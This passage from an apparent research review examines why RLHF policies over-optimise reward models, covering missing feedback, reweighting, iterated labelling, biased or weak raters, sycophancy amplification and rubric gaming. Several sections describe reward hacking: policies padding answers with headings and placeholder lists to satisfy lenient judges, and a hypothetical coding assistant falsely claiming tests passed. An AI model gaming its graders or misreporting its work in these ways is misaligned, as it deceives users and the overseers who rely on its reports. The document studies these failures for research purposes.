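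The two responses at the start of this section are the simplest example of this drawback. If B's true lead over the baseline is 2 points, the pessimistic policy loses a point every time it chooses A. Further training against the same reward model can't correct this, because it adds no new labels for B. At its current win rate of 80%, B would need about 90 comparisons before its lower bound overtook A's.

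## Does labelling or reweighting for the new policy repair the scores?

If the reward model's scores are wrong because nobody has labelled responses like those the policy now writes, labelling such responses should correct the scores. Collecting those labels therefore tests the explanation as well as offering a remedy. Another option, without collecting new labels, is to give more weight to the existing labels on responses that the new policy is likely to write.

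### One reward model, two best fits

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue for reweighting in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces human preferences exactly. Training can then only approximate those preferences, and the best approximation depends on which responses are common.

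Suppose short, medium and long responses have lengths of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model's score is w · length, which can favour long responses or short ones but never medium ones. The reference policy writes 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long responses, and a later policy writes 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Pair | Share of the reference policy's pairs | Share of the later policy's pairs | Chance that a rater picks the longer response |
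|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 36% | 6% | 73% |
| Medium and long | 6% | 36% | 27% |
| Short and long | 12% | 12% | 50% |

The remaining pairs have equal lengths and don't affect w. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a w of about 0.31 on the reference policy's pairs and about −0.31 on the later policy's. A reward model trained on the reference policy's pairs will push the policy towards long responses, and a million more labels from that reference policy would only make the estimate of 0.31 more precise. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

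The argument depends on the reward model being too simple. If some setting of the weights matched the true reward everywhere, that setting would be best for every policy. Training on unlimited labels from the reference policy would then recover it, since a language model gives every response some probability. Large neural networks are far more flexible than a model with a single weight on length, so their errors may come more from a shortage of labels than from being too simple to fit the true reward.

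### Reweighting the old labels

Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for data from the wrong distribution. It multiplies the loss on each comparison of responses a and b by

weight = π(a|x) · π(b|x) / (π₀(a|x) · π₀(b|x))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the labelled responses. In the example, both policies are equally likely to write a medium response, but the later one is six times as likely to write a long one. A medium-long comparison therefore has a weight of 1 × 6 = 6, and a short-medium comparison has a weight of 1/6. Out of 100 reference comparisons, the 6 medium-long pairs now count as 36 and the 36 short-medium pairs count as 6, which is the later policy's mix. The best w changes from 0.31 to −0.31 without a single new label.

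The drawback is that six labels now count as much as 36. Each has a 27% chance of favouring the long response, so there is about a 20% chance that at least half of the six do. With 36 real comparisons, that chance would be about 0.3%.

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound reflects this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reweighted model's loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

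W · (4R + C · √(2 · log(2/δ) / n))

Here n is the number of comparisons, W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and R measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. W multiplies the whole bound because a comparison with weight W can move the average loss W times as far as one with weight 1. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reaching the same bound with W = 10 takes about 100 times as many labels as with W = 1.

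For language models, W can be enormous. In the chatbot experiments, a pair of responses could contain 212 tokens. If the new policy is 10% more likely to write each token, the weight is 1.1²¹², or about 600 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore limit the ratio to 10 and raise the result to the power 0.001, which leaves no weight above 1.0023. A pair whose tokens are each 10% less likely still has a weight of about 0.98, so the correction in their language experiments is very weak.

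They labelled 278,496 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, then retrained the reward model after every 100,000 responses in PPO. At each retraining, they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one. The table gives the share of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | One retraining | Two retrainings |
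|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and small on the chatbot task. Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

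However, much of the improvement seems to come from resetting the KL penalty. In a separate run on summaries, standard training reached a win rate of 59.6%, and resetting the penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. Retraining the reward model once with reweighting added only 1.1 points, and a second retraining brought the win rate to 71.7%. Raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 makes the weights more uneven, but win rates varied between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend. Neither ablation retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the later gains could also come from replacing a reward model that the policy had begun to exploit.

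A small two-dimensional experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is better evidence for the theory. Their reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell under standard training, but reweighting with the full weights brought it close to the maximum in three rounds.

Reweighting can't supply information about responses that nobody labelled, and the same limit applies to learning from logged bandit feedback. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in a million responses, a dataset of 278,496 random pairs has a 57% chance of containing no example of it. Reweighting also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that wrote it, which developers who use public datasets often can't obtain.

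### Collecting new labels from people

Fresh labels don't have this limit. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the other model gave lower scores. They attributed this to a lack of labelled responses in the high-scoring range. Chaudhari and colleagues give the same explanation, noting that the initial model's responses mostly deserve low rewards.

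As a remedy, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to the best current policy and compare its responses. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then a new policy, and repeated the process.

A controlled test compared two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One learned only from responses by early models. The other learned from responses divided equally among early models, best-of-n samples and policies already trained with RLHF. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Since the number of labels was the same, the improvement must have come from which responses were labelled. The test covered only helpfulness and used only one pair of training runs.

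Even with the new labels, the scores were less accurate on responses from RLHF policies than on those from early models. The reward model trained on all the data matched human preferences on 74% of held-out comparisons from early models, 70% of those from best-of-n samples and 67% of those from RLHF policies. Part of this drop is expected, because better policies produce pairs that are closer in quality and so harder to rank.

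*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process at Meta, which collected comparisons in weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each as a test set. Meta also kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training mix throughout, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped. Each batch provided both more labels and newer ones, so their effects can't be separated here.

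### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of repeated labelling. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Most results cover eight random seeds.

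After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed to below zero once it had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance with each of these ways of using the labels:

| Labels used in the fourth round | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | No collapse |
| Equal samples from all four rounds | 1,000 | No collapse, slightly better |
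| All labels from all four rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use no more labels than the first round. As in Bai and colleagues' test, changing which responses were labelled was enough to improve the policy. Quadrupling the number of labels improved it further. However, the first reward model may have been unusually easy to exploit, since its 1,000 comparisons fall below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

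Wolf and colleagues also found that improvements became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. One reason is that the repair works only for responses similar to the labelled data. When they put proxy and gold scores on the same scale, the two distributions came together as the policy approached the kind of responses in the labelled data, then separated again as it moved further away. This happened in every round, but most rapidly in the first.

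New labels also did little for a policy that had already over-optimised. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become so similar that reinforcement learning had little variety to work with. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady progress, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

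Further rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to fully repair the scores. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the responses of a policy optimised against it would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slight change in the reward model can give a very different response the highest score.

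### Which responses are worth labelling?

The current policy's responses are the obvious ones to label, since the reward model has to score them next. Best-of-n samples from that policy are also useful to label, because they show where further optimisation would take it.

Labelling the right responses can also fail to repair the scores if labellers are asked the wrong question. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses. The labels showed what to avoid but included few examples of an excellent reply. Many early policies then recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More labels of this kind would not have helped much, so the researchers planned to ask for the best response instead.

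Active learning aims to label the pairs that would teach the reward model most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs that are nearly tied, and reports better reward model accuracy and best-of-n results than existing methods. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label's information about the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so labelling a tied pair provides about 14 times as much information.

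But two responses that the reward model scores almost equally may not be almost equally good. In the two-feature example, the trained model scores ten units of padding well above three units of quality, so a rule that selects near ties would never pick that pair, and the error would go uncorrected.

Other methods select comparisons that differ in ways the existing data rarely do. Liu and colleagues describe one based on D-optimal design, a statistical criterion that favours the comparisons that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. In the two-feature example with 1% of pairs differing by (1, −1), adding another (1, −1) pair, whose label helps separate quality from length, increases the determinant about 99 times as much as adding another (1, 1) pair, if both are equally close. Liu and colleagues warn that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model,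 and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the computation needed to track uncertainty by updating it in a small subspace of the network's parameters after each label.

Labelling only what the policy already tends to write can also miss good responses that it rarely writes. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) attributes the benefit of online labels partly to exploration, the deliberate search for informative prompts and responses. An exploratory rule can use the same uncertainty estimates as pessimism, but favour uncertain responses instead of penalising them. In the earlier example, a pessimistic policy chose response A, with 1,000 comparisons, over response B, with five. A developer using the exploratory rule would label B, because its upper bound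 is 3.6 and A's is 1.1.

Exploration becomes harder as training proceeds because reinforcement learning makes the policy's responses less varied. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting comparisons from several checkpoints and rounds at once.

### Adapting the reward model without new human labels

Repeated human labelling is slow and expensive, so several recent methods try to adapt the reward model using only unlabelled text, its own scores or another model's judgments.

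*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which trains a reward model using labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. The reward model learns from the source labels in the usual way while a small network called a critic estimates how far apart the two domains' hidden states are. Training also adjusts the language model to reduce that distance. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is at most the source error plus a multiple of the distance between the two domains' text.

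They tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model:

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Formal to noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 |

The unlabelled text shows the model what target responses look like, but not which are better. DIAL works if the features that made responses good in the source domain also make them good in the target domain, and matching the two sets of hidden states can't ensure this. If good target responses landed where bad source responses were, and bad target responses landed where good source responses were, the distance between the two sets could be zero while every ranking was wrong. On the essays, a reward model trained on target labels reached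 0.855, so most of the gap remained.

These tests cover changes of language, style or task, not a policy drifting during reinforcement learning. Applying DIAL to such a policy could be risky. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, making their hidden states resemble those of ordinary answers could remove the feature that shows the padded answers are worse.

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, adapts the reward model during reinforcement learning. It feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model as an extra input. After each policy update, it labels the highest-scoring response in a group of responses to the same prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trains the new input layers and the scoring layer on that pair. It also adds a loss term that widens the differences between scores within a group.

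These labels are the reward model's own opinions, so training on them can reinforce its mistakes. Yet R2M produced better policies than a fixed reward model under the same reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Reward model | Chat win rate, Llama 3 8B | Summary win rate, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own rankings | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

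Training on the model's own rankings helped slightly on chat but hurt considerably on summaries, so the rankings alone can't explain R2M's results. Replacing the policy's hidden states with random noise lowered the chat win rate to 26.4%. The hidden states therefore seem to be the useful addition, since they carry what another pretrained network has learned about the text. The study found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

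R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. This suggests better features, but those comparisons contain fixed responses from other models, so they don't show whether R2M corrected the scores that its own policy had learned to exploit.

Agreement between responses is another substitute for labels. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as better than one outside it. The method did worse than standard training in three of four settings. When a policy repeatedly makes the same mistake, it produces a large group of wrong answers, which the method rewards.

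A stronger outside judge can supply information that neither the policy nor the reward model has. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends only the uncertain pairs to a more capable language model and uses that model's verdicts directly in the policy update. The paper leaves retraining the reward model on these verdicts as an extension, so the reward model's scores don't change. The judge also can't correct the reward model's confident errors, because it never receives those pairs.

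## How much of over-optimisation comes from missing feedback rather than other faults?

New labels can correct a reward model only if they record what people really want. To separate missing feedback from other faults, suppose that the same raters, working in the same way, labelled every possible response as often as necessary. A flexible enough reward model could then reproduce their judgments everywhere, and no score would depend on extrapolation. Any remaining over-optimisation would have another cause, such as biased raters, raters who can't check what matters, or a single score for people who disagree. (A reward model too simple to fit the labels, as in Ackermann and colleagues' example, would also remain a problem.)

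### Raters who favour the wrong things

Random rating mistakes mostly average out with more labels. If raters pick the worse of two responses by accident one time in five, enough labels on the pair will still show which is better. Many gold-model experiments have this kind of label noise.

Collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters choose a response that agrees with it over one that corrects it. The Bradley-Terry model gives agreeing a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^4.1, or about 58. A policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 94% of the time afterwards. Ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of the 0.41 advantage more precise.

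Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Optimisation makes the policy agree with a false belief more often exactly when the average of e^(score/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When optimisation is light, comparing the average scores is enough. When it is strong, a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can make the policy agree more often, even if corrections score higher on average. Missing feedback could produce those extreme scores, so a sycophantic policy does not prove that the raters were biased. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

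Developers often check label quality by measuring how well raters agree, but this can't detect a bias that all the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce such biases.

Reward models can also have biases that people don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human judges on pairs of responses that differed in one deliberately altered feature. Miscalibration against the human judgments was over 50% for vague answers and for jargon, but only about 15% for structured formatting. The reward models' preference for structure is therefore close to people's, but much of their preference for vagueness and jargon must come from something other than human preferences. Labels on pairs that isolate those two features should help correct these biases. However, the study's judges may have different preferences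 from the raters who labelled the reward models' training data.

### Raters who cannot check what matters

Suppose a coding assistant reports that all tests passed, and the rater can't run the tests. A true report deserves a 5 and a false one a 1. If the rater thinks such reports are true 90% of the time, the expected rating is 4.6 whether or not the report is true. An honest report of a partial fix gets a 3, so training favours claiming success even when the code doesn't work. Collecting more ratings from raters who can't run the tests wouldn't change the expected rating, but letting them run the tests would allow them to tell true reports from false ones.

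In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how better checking affects rubric-based training, where a language model judges each response against a list of criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other settings the same. Three frontier models then checked the judges' verdicts.

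| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. Both judges scored every response during training, so the difference came from the quality of the feedback, not its coverage.

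The weak judge is a trained model, so some of its errors may reflect gaps in its training. But the mix of errors barely shifted as the policy changed. The most common error, at 33%, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. This looks more like an ordinary grading mistake than a failure on unfamiliar text.

### One score for people who disagree

A single score can mislead the policy even if every rater judges accurately. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A to response B, and the other 40% strongly prefer B:

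| | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 4 | 3 |
| 40% of people | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.8 |

B has the higher average rating, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so it gets the higher Bradley-Terry score. With β at 0.1, a policy that started with equal shares of A and B would end up writing A 98% of the time. Its average rating would fall from 3.3 to 2.8, even though both responses have unlimited labels.

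More comparisons would only confirm that A wins 60% of the time. Ratings would show that B is better on average, and recording who gave each label would reveal the two groups. A policy that could identify a user's group could then give each person their favourite and average 4.4.

Disagreement persists even when raters apply narrow criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human graders and found agreement of 79 to 81 on the F1 scale, where 100 would mean identical verdicts. They note that this is within the range of agreement between human graders. However, the figure doesn't measure how much over-optimisation results from the disagreement.

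### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO still over-optimises. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged the policies' win rates, which rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With loose KL constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

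The loss leaves room for this because it depends only on how training changes the odds between the two labelled responses. Suppose the reference policy writes each of them 10% of the time:

| Policy | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| One possible result | 18.2% | 1.8% | 80% |
| Another possible result | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% |

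In both results, the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the last row, the policy writes the preferred response half as often as before. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so the lost probability has moved to responses that don't appear in any label.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that conflicting labels can leave infinitely many policies with the lowest possible loss, including policies that give probability to responses that are not in the data. They also trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three training methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the two labelled sequences less likely.

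This is good evidence that missing feedback can affect a policy trained without a separate reward model, but it doesn't prove that missing feedback caused the falls in win rate. An unlabelled response may be better than either labelled one. In the summary experiments, win rates at first rose while the probability of the preferred responses fell, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in this probability may be necessary for improvement. Biases in the human labels, such as a preference for length, could also have contributed to the falls in win rate.

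### Over-optimisation when every response gets a score

In rubric-based training, by contrast, the judge scores every response the policy writes. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini (the proxy) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the gold judge) graded the policy's responses to prompts from separate benchmarks.

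| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score | 31.2%, near step 240 | 67.5%, near step 200 |
| Gold score at step 600 | About 28% | About 46% |
| Average gap between proxy and gold, steps 400 to 600 | 40.3 points | 37.2 points |

On the medical questions, the proxy score kept rising, reaching 72%, while the gold score fell. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make the curves diverge, but they accept that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changes. On the science questions, every late response also reached the length limit, so answers that stopped partway may account for some of the fall.

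Every response here received a score, so the feedback was incomplete in the checking and in the rubric. The proxy's errors almost all favoured the policy: it credited many criteria that the gold judge rejected, but rejected at most 3.1% that the gold judge accepted. The training rubrics also contained generic criteria, such as being well organised, that a policy can meet with little content. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Both judges graded the same criteria, so the gap between them reflects only differences in checking, but the fall in the gold score could come from either the checking or the rubric.

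Mahmoud and colleagues found direct evidence of incomplete rubrics. Even when the policy was trained with a stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Scoring more responses with the same rubric would not correct this, although adding the missing criteria might.

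Yang and colleagues try to reduce over-optimisation by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average late gold score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The method adds no feedback, so the harm depends partly on how consistently training rewards a flaw. However, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, and each condition was run only once.

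### When correcting one bias strengthens another

If raters or reward models favour length, an obvious remedy is to penalise it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can shift optimisation towards another feature that correlates with quality. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a public reward model, with and without a penalty on each token, using four random seeds for each setting:

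| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused both to change.

The explanation is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy learned to sound confident because that was another way to earn a high score. But expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty could remove them even if the reward model's scores did not depend on confidence. Repeating the experiment with such a reward model would test this. Rafailov and colleagues' results also suggest that length isn't the only feature involved, because correcting for it in DPO did not stop over-optimisation.

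Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this kind of substitution. They keep the reward model, the correction, the test responses and their true rewards the same and change only the reference policy, so every test score is identical. Yet the correction succeeds with one reference policy, shifts optimisation to another bias with a second, and removes useful information with a third. The reference policy matters because it determines which responses optimisation can easily reach, which a fixed test set doesn't reflect.

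To test whether a correction to a reward model works, researchers can use the model to train a policy or select responses before and after the correction, then measure both true quality and other biases in the results. One study surveyed 30 published works and found that none reported enough to confirm that a correction had succeeded. In the study's own tests, one published correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models, but best-of-n accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points with one of the five.

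A reward model might reward confidence in place of correctness for several reasons. Raters may like confidence, or the labels may never have separated it from correctness. Addressing both causes would require labels on confident wrong answers from raters who can check the facts.

### How strong are the causal claims?

Chaudhari and colleagues call inaccurate generalisation one of the primary causes of reward hacking. Their coverage argument shows that a reward model can fit its labels and still give wrong scores, but it doesn't measure how much harm those scores do or compare it with the harm from rater bias.

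The gold-model experiments provide stronger evidence. A gold model evaluates each full response by one standard, and in many of these experiments its labels contain no random errors, so relative to the gold standard they have none of the human faults described here. Policies still over-optimised, which shows that missing feedback and the reward model's own limits are enough to cause the problem. The tests by Wolf and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues isolate the effect of coverage further, because they changed which responses had labels but not how many.

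Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is similarly strong evidence for faulty judgment as a cause, because it changed the judge while still scoring every response. Missing feedback and faulty judgment can therefore each cause over-optimisation without the other. We can't tell from these experiments how much each contributes in ordinary RLHF, because the gold-model studies exclude human faults by design and the rubric studies use AI judges.

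Remedies have the same limitation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that its method, BSPO, mainly addresses errors on out-of-distribution responses and assumes a well-trained reward model. BSPO's success in a gold-model experiment doesn't show how well it would work with biased labels.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader theory, in which reward hacking arises when developers compress complex human goals into a simple score, optimise it strongly, and let policies and evaluators adapt to each other. This theory covers biased raters, missing labels and incomplete rubrics alike, so it also gives no way to tell which matters most.

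### An experiment to apportion the causes

To measure how much each cause contributes, a single experiment would have to vary both coverage and label quality. Some reward models would learn from labels on the reference policy's responses, and others from an equal number of labels spread across successive policies. Within each group, half the labels would come from ordinary raters and half from experts with the time and tools to check each response. Independent experts would then judge all the policies at the same stages of training.

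The results might look like this, with invented numbers for how far true quality falls after its peak:

| Responses labelled | Ordinary raters | Experts with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's only | 10 points | 6 points |
| Successive policies' | 4 points | 1 point |

Better coverage would prevent 6 points of the fall with ordinary raters and 5 with experts. Better judgment would prevent 4 points with the original coverage and 3 with the improved coverage. Because the causes interact, neither has a fixed share of the fall, but coverage would matter more in this case. Repeating the experiment with larger reward models and with separate scores for groups that disagree would test the remaining explanations.

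No one appears to have published this experiment for RLHF, though several studies have run parts of it. Wolf and colleagues varied coverage, and Mahmoud and colleagues separated judging errors from gaps in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to a judge and studies how they lead to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues still list the amplification of reward-model errors under optimisation as one of the field's most important open problems.

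Researchers could simulate this experiment fairly cheaply by adding a known bias to a gold model's labels, varying which responses it labels, and using the original gold model to judge the policies. But the bias would be artificial. Estimating how much over-optimisation comes from each cause with real raters would require experts to judge every policy at several points in training.
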